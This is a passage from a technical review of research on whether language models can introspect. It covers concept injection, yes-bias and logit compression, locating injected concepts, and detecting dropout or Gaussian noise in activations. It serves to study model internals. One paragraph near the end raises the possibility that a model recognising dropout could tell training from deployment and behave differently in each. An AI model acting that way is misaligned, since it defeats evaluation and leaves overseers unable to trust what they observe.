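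- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state internally, instead of just turning the state into words.

The experiment tests grounding by changing the model's state, and internality by requiring the model to claim detection before it names the concept. Metacognitive representation is harder to test. If a researcher stimulates neurons that favour the word "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having recognised anything. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. A vector for "bread" favours the word "bread", but there is no obvious reason for it to favour "yes", so a correct "yes" seems to need a step beyond making a word more likely. This reasoning fails if injections favour "yes" for some unrelated reason.

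Lindsey cautions that the models usually fail, that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised, that the experiments used few prompts, and that injection puts a model in a situation it never meets in use. When a model adds that an injected thought felt intense or intrusive, nobody can check the description, and the model may have made it up. The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of the replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

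### The push towards "yes"

A low false-alarm rate normally shows that an observer isn't saying "yes" indiscriminately. This assumes that the observer uses the same criterion for saying "yes" on trials with and without a signal, which may not be true under concept injection. If the injection itself makes "yes" more likely, it does so only on injection trials. Hits then rise while false alarms stay at zero, so the push raises d' and is mistaken for sensitivity.

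Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. But counting answers can hide a push, because the effect on the answer depends on where the question started. The relevant quantity is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Suppose an injection adds 4 to this difference for every question:

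| Question | Difference before | Difference after | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 | +1 | 4.7% | 73% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −6 | 0.005% | 0.25% |

Someone who counted answers would conclude that the injection had affected only the first question.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how far the logit for "yes" exceeded the logit for "no" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They injected a concept into the tokens of one sentence and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. They then repeated the injections with factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With the strongest injection at the first layer, the difference between the logits rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual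 ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

The same setting gave a detection accuracy of 97.3%, but only after an adjustment. Without an injection, the difference for the detection question was −3.96. Hahami and colleagues subtracted this baseline and counted any result above zero as a detection, so any move towards "yes" was enough. The average raw difference after the injection was −3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77, so the model still leaned towards "no". If "yes" and "no" were the only options, the injection would have raised the chance of "yes" from about 2% to 32%. The 97.3% therefore shows that the injection reliably moved the logits, and the factual questions show that it did so regardless of what the question was about.

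*Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025), a forum post, reports a similar result for Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model and some smaller ones. As Godet increased the strength of an "all caps" vector, the model moved towards "yes" both when asked about injected thoughts and when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. At intermediate strengths it answered yes to the first question and no to the second, so it would have passed a test that counted answers. A commenter tried other concepts on two Gemma 2 models and found that the curves for the two questions separated clearly for "sandwich" but much less for "water".

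Godet suggests that steering confuses the model, which weakens any preference it had. In another forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan (2026) tests this idea on 14 open models. Questions that began with a strong "no" moved furthest towards "yes", and many that began with a strong "yes" moved towards "no". Sridharan concludes that injection shrinks the model's preference between "yes" and "no" towards zero, which is not quite the same as an affirmative bias. Because the model's default answer to a detection question is "no", either effect would move it towards "yes".

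Compression also complicates the comparison with factual questions. If an injection halves every difference, a detection question that starts at −8 rises by 4, while a factual question that starts at −4 rises by only 2. The detection question moves further even though the model has detected nothing. Sridharan found that the detection question moved 0.013 logits further on average across the models, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the models varied widely, from +4.14 in one Qwen model to −2.83 in another. The near-zero average therefore doesn't rule out that some models could detect an injection, but compression could also produce a large positive score in a model that can't.

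Sridharan also reversed the questions, asking whether the trial was a control trial and whether the Earth is round. If compression is the cause, answers to both should shift towards "no". Several models did this, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether an injection trial was a control trial. Sridharan can't fully explain the exceptions. The pattern was clearer when Sridharan plotted individual questions by their starting point instead of averaging over each model.

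Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, offer evidence against the simplest form of affirmative bias, in which a vector triggers "yes" only because it points partly along a fixed "yes" direction. In Gemma 3 27B, they injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. If this bias were the explanation, at most one of the two could trigger "yes", because the other would push towards "no". Among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected readily, both triggered "yes" in 23.3%. This isn't evidence against compression, because opposite disturbances could both make a model less sure of "no".

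Macar and colleagues also compared stages of training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The assistant version gave no false alarms and still detected some injections. For OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero after direct preference optimisation, the stage at which Fornasiere and colleagues found that the model became more reluctant to say yes. In Macar and colleagues' test, the model also became better at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one. Its hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate before this stage and 9.8 points above it afterwards.

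Even a large model can fail to detect injected concepts. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, though it covers only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model.

### Locating an injection and comparing strengths

A bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify where a concept was injected. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten numbered sentences and injected a concept into one of them. They started Llama's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so it only had to supply the sentence number. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for one number would give 10% accuracy. When they injected the concept at layer 2, Llama identified the correct sentence up to 88% of the time.

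In the other task from Hahami and colleagues, two sentences received the same concept at different strengths, and the model had to say which injection was stronger. They also swapped the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. Accuracy reached 83% when the strengths were 3 and 7, and was generally higher for larger differences. The model succeeded at both tasks only when the concept was injected in early layers. Localization accuracy fell to chance or below for injections at layers 11 to 20, and strength comparison accuracy averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30, compared with 50% for chance.

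Their explanation for this limit begins with attention. Each block's attention consists of several heads, each with its own pattern of attention. They injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how much this increased each head's attention from the end of the prompt to each sentence. At layer 3, attention increased most to the sentence with the injected concept for all 32 heads on every trial. This was true 67–97% of the time in layers 4 to 8, but 37% of the time on average from layer 20 onwards.

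They then looked for the point at which this information became an answer, using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if the model ended there. The correct number was the top choice on 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The model apparently needs 10 to 15 layers to turn the disturbance into a sentence number, and an injection near the end leaves too few layers.

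Hahami and colleagues add that later layers gradually return the residual stream to its normal course, so a late injection fades before it can affect the answer. This is less convincing, because a late injection has fewer layers left in which to fade. The shortage of layers explains the result better. They also observed the attention heads but did not change them to see whether the answer would change. Later experiments have intervened on individual heads.

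Localizing an injection may require less of a model than it seems to. Rubin and colleagues found that even networks with random weights carry traces of an injection's location far from the injection itself. When they injected a vector eight times the typical length into one of nine sentences, a probe placed 256 tokens after the list identified the sentence 21.5% of the time, against 10.9% without an injection. The architecture alone spreads the information, so training only has to connect it to an answer. That connection is fragile, as the accuracy of their trained OLMo model fell from 89.6% when they injected at layer 0 to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6.

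The model may also be judging something other than its activations. *Introspection via localization* (Godet, 2025) asked small models which of five sentences had received an injection, and Gemma 3 27B reached 98% accuracy at its best layer. When Godet instead asked which sentence the model preferred, it chose the injected one only at chance. This shows that the injection doesn't simply push the model towards that sentence's number whatever the question. But a commenter found that a Qwen model located the injection at least as well when asked which sentence was more abstract. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the injected sentence seem more abstract. The model could then have picked that sentence without representing that anyone had altered its processing. Its answer would still depend on its internal state, but what it was judging is uncertain.

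Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, combine detection and localization in one question. They inject a concept into one of ten labelled words or into none, and the model must give that word's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the logits before the model writes anything. The table shows averages over six labelling schemes, such as digits or letters, in their usual order or shuffled.

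| Model | Right label when there was an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

A general push away from "none" could make a model give more labels, but wouldn't help it choose the right one. Llama still gave many false alarms. With shuffled digits, it gave the right label on 36% of injection trials but answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. It could evidently locate some injections, but could rarely report that there hadn't been one. Zou and colleagues also selected the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, so the averages don't describe concepts in general.

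They found that random vectors of the same length led to the right label less often than chance. Rubin and colleagues used concept vectors on half their trials and random vectors on the other half. To reach 89.6% overall, their model must have located at least 79% of the random vectors. The tasks differ in several ways, including the "none" option and whether the injection covers a word or a sentence. A model that fails to report random vectors in one task may therefore still be able to locate them in another.

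Another of Lindsey's experiments controls for a general push towards "yes". Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said the word was intentional. Injecting a different word's vector had less effect, as did injecting the "bread" vector after the reply. The model's answer therefore depended on what its earlier activations contained, although the answer was false.

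### How an injected concept can name itself

Naming the right concept is easier to explain without self-knowledge than saying "yes" is. Once a reply has reached "I detect an injected thought about", a "bread" vector may directly make "bread" the next word, even if the model has recognised nothing. Sridharan calls this concept leakage. It is an example of what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, in which an intervention causes an accurate report without acting through the state being reported.

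To test naming separately from detection, Macar and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a concept and let the model fill in which one. Naming improved as they moved the injection towards the last layers, whereas detection was best when they injected in the middle layers. This would be expected if a vector injected late acts almost directly on the choice of word. Macar and colleagues, like Hahami and colleagues, therefore concentrate on detection.

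Direct influence might also explain the "yes" if a model with a strong tendency to mention bread claims to detect a thought so that it can bring bread up. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of 50 injections. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, and their models still detected a moderate share of injections with no false alarms. It is therefore unlikely that the models said "yes" just to bring up the concept, though these prompts don't help rule out compression.

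Sridharan tested whether the "yes" depends on the particular concept by naming one in the question. For example, a model might be asked whether it detected a thought about oceans when the injected concept was either "oceans" or something unrelated, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched. Sridharan takes this as evidence that the models fail both internality and metacognitive representation. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that could tell only that something was unusual would give the same result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that large open models have this ability, since they can detect an injection while naming the wrong concept.

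A member of the *Latent Introspection* team replied to Sridharan that the experiment had left the steering on while the model generated its answer. Steering at that stage adds noise to the logits Sridharan measured and makes it impossible to rule out leakage. The same objection applies to Lindsey's main experiment, which also kept the vector in place throughout the reply, but it is stronger for naming than for detection. When Hahami and colleagues injected only into the tokens of one sentence, answers to the factual questions still shifted as much as answers to the detection question.

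### Injecting only into earlier text

In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues inject a concept vector into the middle third of the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processes a first message and a fixed reply. They then remove the vector, ask about the injection, begin the model's answer with "The answer is", and measure the probability of "yes". The model writes nothing while the vector is active, so any effect must come through the keys and values, which are attention results that the model stores for earlier tokens and reuses for later ones.

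When the model was given an accurate description of the experiment but no other help, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. In a forum post about the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that this small shift matters because it depends on the injection being present. But the same would be true if the injection made the model slightly more likely to answer "yes" in general.

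The effect was much larger when the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could gain access to its earlier states. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If we treat these probabilities as false-alarm and hit rates, the added text made the model less reluctant to say yes (c fell from 2.8 to 1.3) and made its answer depend far more on the injection (d' rose from 0.13 to 2.15).

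Kulveit and colleagues tested every combination of four descriptions of the experiment and six choices of document, including filler text and an essay on gardening. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from about chance to 84%. It was highest when the filler text was combined with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Wrongly telling the model that someone had changed its weights worked about as well as the accurate description, so a success doesn't show that the model understood what the researcher had done. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Because results vary this much with the prompt, a failure with one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't detect injections.

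They also used several kinds of control question. On plain factual questions, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. As with Lindsey's control, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because these probabilities can start so close to zero that a large shift in logits barely changes them. The document condition moved the detection question by about 4.4 logits, and the same shift would raise the probability of "yes" on a factual question from 0.001% to only 0.08%. Questions of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more useful because their probability of "yes" started near 50% on average. A shift of 4.4 logits would raise 50% to about 99%, but these questions moved by at most 8 percentage points, which rules out an equal push towards "yes" on every question.

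Compression would not change a 50% probability of "yes", so the opinion questions can't exclude it. The 39.9% result can't exclude it either, because it is still below 50%. A result from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, is harder to explain by compression. With the accurate description and the document, its average accuracy was 88.6%. Even if it made no errors on trials without an injection, it must have given "yes" an average probability of at least 77% on trials with one, and compression towards zero can't raise that probability past 50%.

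Other controls leave some doubt. Kulveit and colleagues asked factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The injection changed these answers by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it changed them more than the answers about the injection. It may therefore particularly affect answers to questions the model is unsure about. Random noise of the same size barely changed the answers about injection, so changing those answers does seem to require a meaningful vector.

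The team also tested whether the model could identify the concept with the steering off. They gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to read its choice of number near the last layer. In the best condition, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits for perfect identification. The model picked "programming" almost every time that concept was injected, but never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were injected.

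An active "programming" vector might make the word "programming" more likely, but it shouldn't make the model favour whichever number that word has in a shuffled list. The design therefore rules out the simplest form of leakage, though a trace of the concept could still remain in the stored keys and values and make the matching item stand out. Kulveit and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim second-order monitoring. They also found that identification was best with a poetic prompt under which the model could hardly tell whether anything had been injected. Information about the concept can evidently influence which item the model chooses even when the model can't reliably report that it was injected.

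## Testing whether models notice random noise in their activations

Unlike a concept vector, dropout and Gaussian noise have no meaning that could show up in a model's answer. Fornasiere and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation LawZero, used these two perturbations to test eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They asked each model to locate a perturbation, to detect one in a single sentence, and to identify whether it was dropout or Gaussian noise.

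The researchers perturb the output of every attention layer and every MLP at each token of one sentence, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. They begin the model's reply with "the answer is:" and take the most probable next token as its answer, so the model never writes anything it could inspect for signs of damage. Each test has at least 1,000 trials and 20 versions of the prompt, with sentences taken from Wikipedia. Two sets of synthetic sentences gave much the same results, so memorised text is unlikely to have affected the findings.

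### Setting the range of strengths

If the noise is too weak, there is nothing to detect, and if it is too strong, the model can't answer any question. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore set a lower and an upper bound on its strength for each model and each kind of perturbation.

For the lower bound, they show the model two copies of a sentence, labelled A and B, perturb one and ask which one was perturbed. The bound is the first strength at which accuracy moves away from 50%. For the upper bound, they show two sentences on different subjects, perturb one and ask an easy question, such as which sentence is about animals. The bound is the first strength at which accuracy falls below 95%. For the final version of Olmo 3.1 32B, the range was 0.26 to 0.66 for the dropout rate and 0.02 to 0.08 for the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. The later tests use eleven strengths spread across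 each range.

Some ranges are very narrow. In an earlier version of the study, Llama 3.1 8B's range for Gaussian noise was only 0.010 to 0.011. The model began to fail the easy questions almost as soon as it could locate the noise.

### Locating the perturbed sentence

The first version of the study covered four models. All of them located both kinds of perturbation with about 80% accuracy or more once the perturbation was strong enough, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. Most could reach 90% even when the sentence was only three tokens long.

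The easy questions also serve as a control. If noise made a model choose the perturbed sentence regardless of the question, its accuracy on these questions would drop to 50%, because the perturbed sentence is the right answer only half the time. But accuracy stayed above 95% throughout the range.

This rules out a strong bias towards choosing the perturbed sentence. A modest bias could still go undetected, as with the factual questions in concept-injection tests, because it might decide a close choice between A and B without changing a confident answer about animals. A question with no right answer, such as which sentence somebody picked by tossing a coin, would be a more sensitive check. Godet's test with injected concepts used such a question, asking models which sentence they preferred, and found no bias.

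A model might also pick the perturbed sentence because its words look improbable. As a language model reads, it gives each token a probability, so it could in principle choose the sentence with the lower total. Fornasiere and colleagues write B\* for a perturbed second copy and test two versions of this idea:

p(B\* | A) < p(A)

p(B\* | A) < p(B | A)

The first inequality, which compares the perturbed copy with the intact copy before it, was false because a sentence is easy to predict when it has just appeared, with or without noise. The second, which compares the perturbed copy with the same copy left intact, was also false for most models because the perturbation made the copy more probable. The researchers suspect that the prompt leads models to predict an altered copy.

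So the models weren't simply choosing the less probable sentence. They could still have used probability in another way, since a consistent rise in probability is also a cue, but they would have had to estimate how probable an undisturbed copy should be. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that models may instead track how far the activations are from their normal range, but leave this question for later work.

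Olmo learned to locate perturbations late in the first stage of pretraining. Across ten snapshots from that stage, its accuracy stayed near chance until the last few. The model could answer the easy comprehension questions well before then. Rubin and colleagues found that, in a closely related model, a probe could read the location of an injection much earlier in training, so the delay probably came from learning to use that information to answer.

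### Detecting a perturbation in a single sentence

When a model sees only one sentence, it must answer yes or no without an intact copy for comparison. On trials without a perturbation, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. Most models answered yes more often as the perturbation got stronger, but Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well.

To check whether the perturbations made models more likely to say "yes" in general, the researchers applied the same perturbations and asked twelve other questions. The correct answer was no for four of them, such as whether the sentence was in French, and yes for another four, such as whether it was in English. The other four had no right answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. No model said yes on more than 17.1% of trials when the correct answer was no, and only Qwen3-32B and Olmo exceeded 6.4%. On the questions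 with no right answer, the share of "yes" answers reflected each model's usual preference.

The coin questions are the most useful of the three kinds because models have no firm answer to them, which makes a small bias toward "yes" easier to detect. Still, an error rate of 17.1% is high for a question as easy as whether a sentence is in French, and it suggests that strong perturbations caused some mistaken "yes" answers in at least one model.

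### Sensitivity and criterion in Olmo

Olmo's accuracy at locating perturbations is compatible with its reluctance to say yes. For a choice between two sentences, signal detection theory predicts an accuracy of

Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance along the bell curve back into a proportion. An accuracy of 95% requires a d' of about 2.3. A model with that sensitivity and a criterion strict enough to give false alarms on 1% of trials would answer yes to half of the perturbed sentences. If the criterion allowed false alarms on only 0.01% of trials, it would answer yes to about 8% of them.

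Fornasiere and colleagues first suspected that safety training had taught Olmo to deny perturbations. They tested the base model and snapshots taken after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning.

The base model located perturbations almost perfectly, yet its yes-or-no answers were at chance both with and without a perturbation. The model's criterion for answering yes can't explain this, because a sensitive observer who says yes about half the time should say it more often when there is a perturbation. The base model evidently had the information but didn't use it to answer this question. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered yes more often as the perturbation got stronger.

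DPO then made "yes" answers rarer, with an even larger effect on the questions with no right answer. The reluctance to answer "yes" therefore isn't specific to questions about the model's own processing, which counts against the idea that Olmo had learned to deny perturbations in particular.

One result casts some doubt on the researchers' conclusion that DPO raised only the criterion and left sensitivity unchanged. The lowest dropout rate that moved localization accuracy away from chance rose from 0.06 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.26 after DPO, although the lowest effective level of Gaussian noise stayed at 0.02. Olmo may have become less sensitive to mild dropout, or it may have developed a stronger preference for one of the two letters, which weak evidence could not overcome.

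Macar and colleagues tested the same stages with injected concepts but concluded that preference training creates the ability to detect an injection. They fine-tuned the second-stage model on 5,000 preference pairs and measured the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The difference was 14.4 percentage points with ordinary DPO, 0.6 with shuffled pairs and −21.8 with reversed pairs. Training on the preferred answers alone gave −13.5.

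These differences don't prove that sensitivity changed. Suppose an injection leaves a model's average evidence the same but makes it more variable, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 1.7:

| Criterion | False alarms | Hits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−1) | 84.1% | 72.2% | −12.0 points |
| Strict (2) | 2.3% | 12.0% | +9.7 points |

In this invented case, moving the criterion alone turns a negative difference into a positive one. The figures are close to the −11.5 and +9.8 points that Macar and colleagues measured before and after Olmo's own DPO stage. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but a change of criterion could account for both studies if injection makes the evidence more variable. Measuring hits and false alarms at several criteria for each stage would show whether this is the explanation.

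### Naming the perturbation

In the next test, the researchers applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to a single sentence and asked the model which it was, without giving examples. They randomised which option was A and which was B, and the order of the two names. Most models were above chance on average, but for most of them accuracy didn't rise steadily as the dropout or noise got stronger. Gemma 4 31B, for example, became less accurate on Gaussian noise trials as the noise got stronger. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily on both kinds of trial.

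Qwen3-32B has a strong preference for the answer "dropout", which makes its accuracy misleading. To calculate d', we can treat "dropout" as the "yes" answer. At the strongest settings, the model gave it on 99.0% of dropout trials, which is the hit rate. It answered "noise" on 14.5% of noise trials and so "dropout" on the other 85.5%, which is the false-alarm rate:

d' = z(0.990) − z(0.855) = 2.33 − 1.06 = 1.27

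| Strength | "Dropout" on dropout trials | "Noise" on noise trials | Average accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 95.8% | 4.4% | 50.1% | 0.02 | −1.7 |
| Strongest | 99.0% | 14.5% | 56.8% | 1.27 | −1.7 |

The preference for "dropout" hardly changed, while sensitivity rose from almost nothing to a moderate level. An observer with the same d' and no preference would be right on about 74% of trials. The estimate of d' is imprecise because a small change in a hit rate near 99% has a large effect on z. With 1,000 trials of each kind, the margin of error for d' would run from about 1.0 to 1.5.

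Results with different names for the same perturbations, "masking" for dropout and "jitter" for noise, give further support. Qwen3-32B had almost no preference between the two names, and at the strongest setting it answered "jitter" on 86.7% of noise trials. It also answered "masking" more often on dropout trials as the dropout rate rose. Even if it had answered "masking" on only half of the dropout trials, d' would be about 1.1.

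This result also makes compression an unlikely explanation, because compression couldn't move an even choice to 86.7%.

### Salience and the control labels

The model may register only how much a perturbation disturbs its processing, not which kind it is. The usable ranges for dropout and noise don't rule this out. Their end points are similar, but dropout and noise at the same relative position within those ranges may still disrupt processing by different amounts.

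As dropout got stronger, the model's "noise" answers fell from 4.2% to 1.0%. They should have risen if the model answered "noise" whenever the disturbance was large, a rule that would beat chance if the strongest noise disturbed the model more than the strongest dropout. Stronger noise also made "dropout" answers less common, so the opposite rule, answering "dropout" whenever the disturbance is large, fails too.

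A more complicated rule could still make both curves rise. This could happen if the model answered "dropout" to moderate disturbances and "noise" to severe ones, and even the strongest dropout was only a moderate disturbance. To test this, a researcher could adjust dropout and noise until they had the same effect on the model's output, then check whether the model could still tell them apart.

The researchers also replaced the two names with about 50 other pairs while still applying dropout or noise. The pairs included "X" and "Y", "vanilla" and "chocolate", "weak" and "strong", invented words, and the original names spelled backwards. Apart from synonyms of dropout and noise, no pair produced the same double rise in either Qwen model. These controls rule out the possibility that the perturbations simply push the models towards whichever option comes first, and make it unlikely that they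 would sort any two words this way by chance. The failure of "weak" and "strong" is also evidence against the models simply judging how intense the perturbation is.

But the controls can't show how the model connects a perturbation to its name. Dropout might make words related to masking more probable, and noise might do the same for words related to jitter, without the model representing anything about its own processing. Unrelated labels would not reveal such a link. The link may also apply only to the correct names. The study lists "blanking" and "fuzzing", which are close in meaning to dropout and noise, among the other perturbations, but reports no control pair that behaved like the correct names.

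### Learning the names from examples

Fornasiere and colleagues then gave the models up to nine pairs of examples before the test sentence. Each pair contained one sentence with dropout and one with noise, both correctly labelled. Most models improved with more examples, and three exceeded 75% accuracy on average across all strengths. Llama 3.1 8B stayed around chance. Olmo also stayed near chance on average, though its accuracy rose with the dropout rate.

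With one pair of examples, Qwen3-32B was close to chance when both perturbations were weak and reached at least 60% accuracy when both were strong. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was not just learning which perturbation was stronger. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because dropout and noise may still differ in how noticeable they are at their highest strengths.

They next swapped the labels in the examples, so that dropout was labelled "noise" and noise was labelled "dropout". They compare this to the Stroop test, where people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink don't match. The models that had been above chance without examples could still learn the swapped labels, but more slowly or less well than the correct ones. Models can therefore learn an arbitrary rule from the examples, but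 they seem to start with some preference for the right one. A general preference for the word "dropout" wouldn't explain this, because both labellings use that word.

Salience did matter when the labels had no relevant meaning. For Qwen3-32B with one pair of examples, swapping "X" and "Y" had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on which perturbation was stronger. Fornasiere and colleagues explain on their project page that, with the labels "rotation" and "permutation", the model learned better when "permutation" named the stronger perturbation. The advantage of the correct names, by contrast, held for most combinations of strengths. Gemma 4 31B showed a weaker version of this pattern, though it had not improved steadily without examples.

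### Random vectors that models miss

In some of the concept-injection studies, models barely responded to random vectors. In Zou and colleagues' study, Gemma-3-12B claimed an injection on 4.6% of trials with random vectors and 6.7% of trials with no injection, and the other two models also showed no sign of detecting random vectors. In Kulveit and colleagues' experiment, random noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. In one condition, though, the noise raised it by 10.9 points.

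These experiments used much less noise than they may seem to have used. Zou and colleagues perturbed one token at one layer. Fornasiere and colleagues added fresh noise to two outputs in every block, for every token in a sentence. In a model with 64 blocks, each token receives 128 random additions. Before later blocks respond to the noise, the sum of these additions has a standard deviation about 11 times (√128) that of a single one. Rubin and colleagues injected one random vector throughout a sentence and got intermediate results. When they injected at layer 6, their model located random vectors 32.6% of the time and concept vectors 42.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

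Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that vectors of equal length needn't have equal effects. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the directions the model uses, so it disturbs the model less than a meaningful vector of the same length. Ferrara therefore recommends matching perturbations by their effect on the model's output. Otherwise, a model's failure to detect random vectors may show only that they disturbed it less.

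Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether their computation had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, each with one changed and one unchanged trial, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Yet linear probes detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. After Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B for the task, it reached a d' of 5.15 on new perturbations, so the test could register success.

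Part of this failure may come from the model's criterion, meaning its threshold for answering yes. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, which fixes the AUROC at 0.5 however sensitive the model is. Its stated confidence in that answer varied with whether there had been a change, with an AUROC of 0.647, which a yes-or-no test alone would have missed.

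### What remains unexplained

Fornasiere and colleagues asked models about the perturbation itself, using noise strengths at which the models could still answer at least 95% of easy questions correctly. They did not test whether a model knows that noise has made its answers worse. A model could identify Gaussian noise in a sentence and remain just as confident in a wrong answer about that sentence. The study supports the claim that some models' reports about random noise depend on their internal state, and the prompt alone could not have supplied the answers. It doesn't show that these reports come from second-order monitoring, or that they help a model judge its own reliability.

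The researchers are not surprised that the activations contain information about which perturbation was applied, because a simple probe should be able to tell dropout from noise. They are puzzled by how a model connects the effect of a perturbation to what it learned about that perturbation from text. According to the technical reports on the first four models, the developers used neither perturbation in training, so these models had no obvious opportunity to learn the connection from experience.

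They suggest testing models that were trained with dropout or noise, and letting models reason in writing before they answer. They are interested in such models partly because developers mainly use dropout during training, so a model that recognised it might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

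## Telling access to internal states from noticing that something is odd

A model that reports an injected thought, or picks out the sentence with noise in it, may only have noticed that something is unusual. A strange prompt is also unusual, and anyone can recognize that without access to the model's activations. Singh and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to call such reports introspection. They set two conditions for a convincing test and apply them to two well-known kinds of experiment.

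### Two conditions for a test

The first condition is privileged access, which here means that the model can't get the right answer from the input alone. If X is the input, h the model's hidden state and Y the fact the model has to report, we can write the condition as

I(Y; X) = 0 and I(Y; h) > 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another.

An undisturbed model can't meet this condition exactly, because its hidden state follows from its input and weights, and anyone with a copy of the model could compute Y from X. In practice, the condition has to mean that some limited observer, such as a simple classifier that sees only the words, can't predict Y. Perturbations avoid this difficulty. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to inject a concept, nobody can work out the result from the prompt, however much computing power they have.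 Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments meet the first condition by design.

The second condition is second-order computation, the basis of second-order monitoring. A report that merely depends on a hidden state doesn't meet this condition, because everything a model does depends on its hidden states. For example, a model classifies the sentiment of a film review using its activations, but this isn't usually considered introspection.

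Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding notion of introspection. Some philosophers think people know their own minds through a kind of inner perception, or through thoughts about their thoughts. Others think people infer their own states much as they infer other people's, or find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. The two conditions concern only the first group of theories, so a model could fail them and still introspect in one of the weaker senses.

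Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for the second condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. But they suggest that a state meaning "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. A researcher could check whether the state responds only to the size of the activations by finding ordinary prompts that produce large activations and injections that don't, then seeing which the model reports.

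### Labels made from a model's own activations

In some experiments, researchers ask a model to predict labels that they have derived from its activations. They compare this to biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or another bodily signal and learn to control it. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment of this kind by Ji-An and colleagues, which works as follows:

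1. A model reads several hundred first-person sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a baby that one loves or hates her.
2. The researchers choose a direction w in the space of hidden states and compute w · h for each sentence.
3. They split the sentences into two groups by this value and give each group a label.
4. In a fresh run, the model sees some of the sentences with their labels and predicts the label of a new one.

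Ji-An and colleagues chose the direction either by training a probe to tell unethical acts from acceptable ones or by using principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Models predicted the labels better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign that models can monitor their own activations.

If a direction separates kind acts from unkind ones, anyone can learn its labels by reading the sentences. To remove this cue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The resulting direction still gave each sentence a definite position, but that position no longer had an obvious meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if the model had always chosen the more common label.

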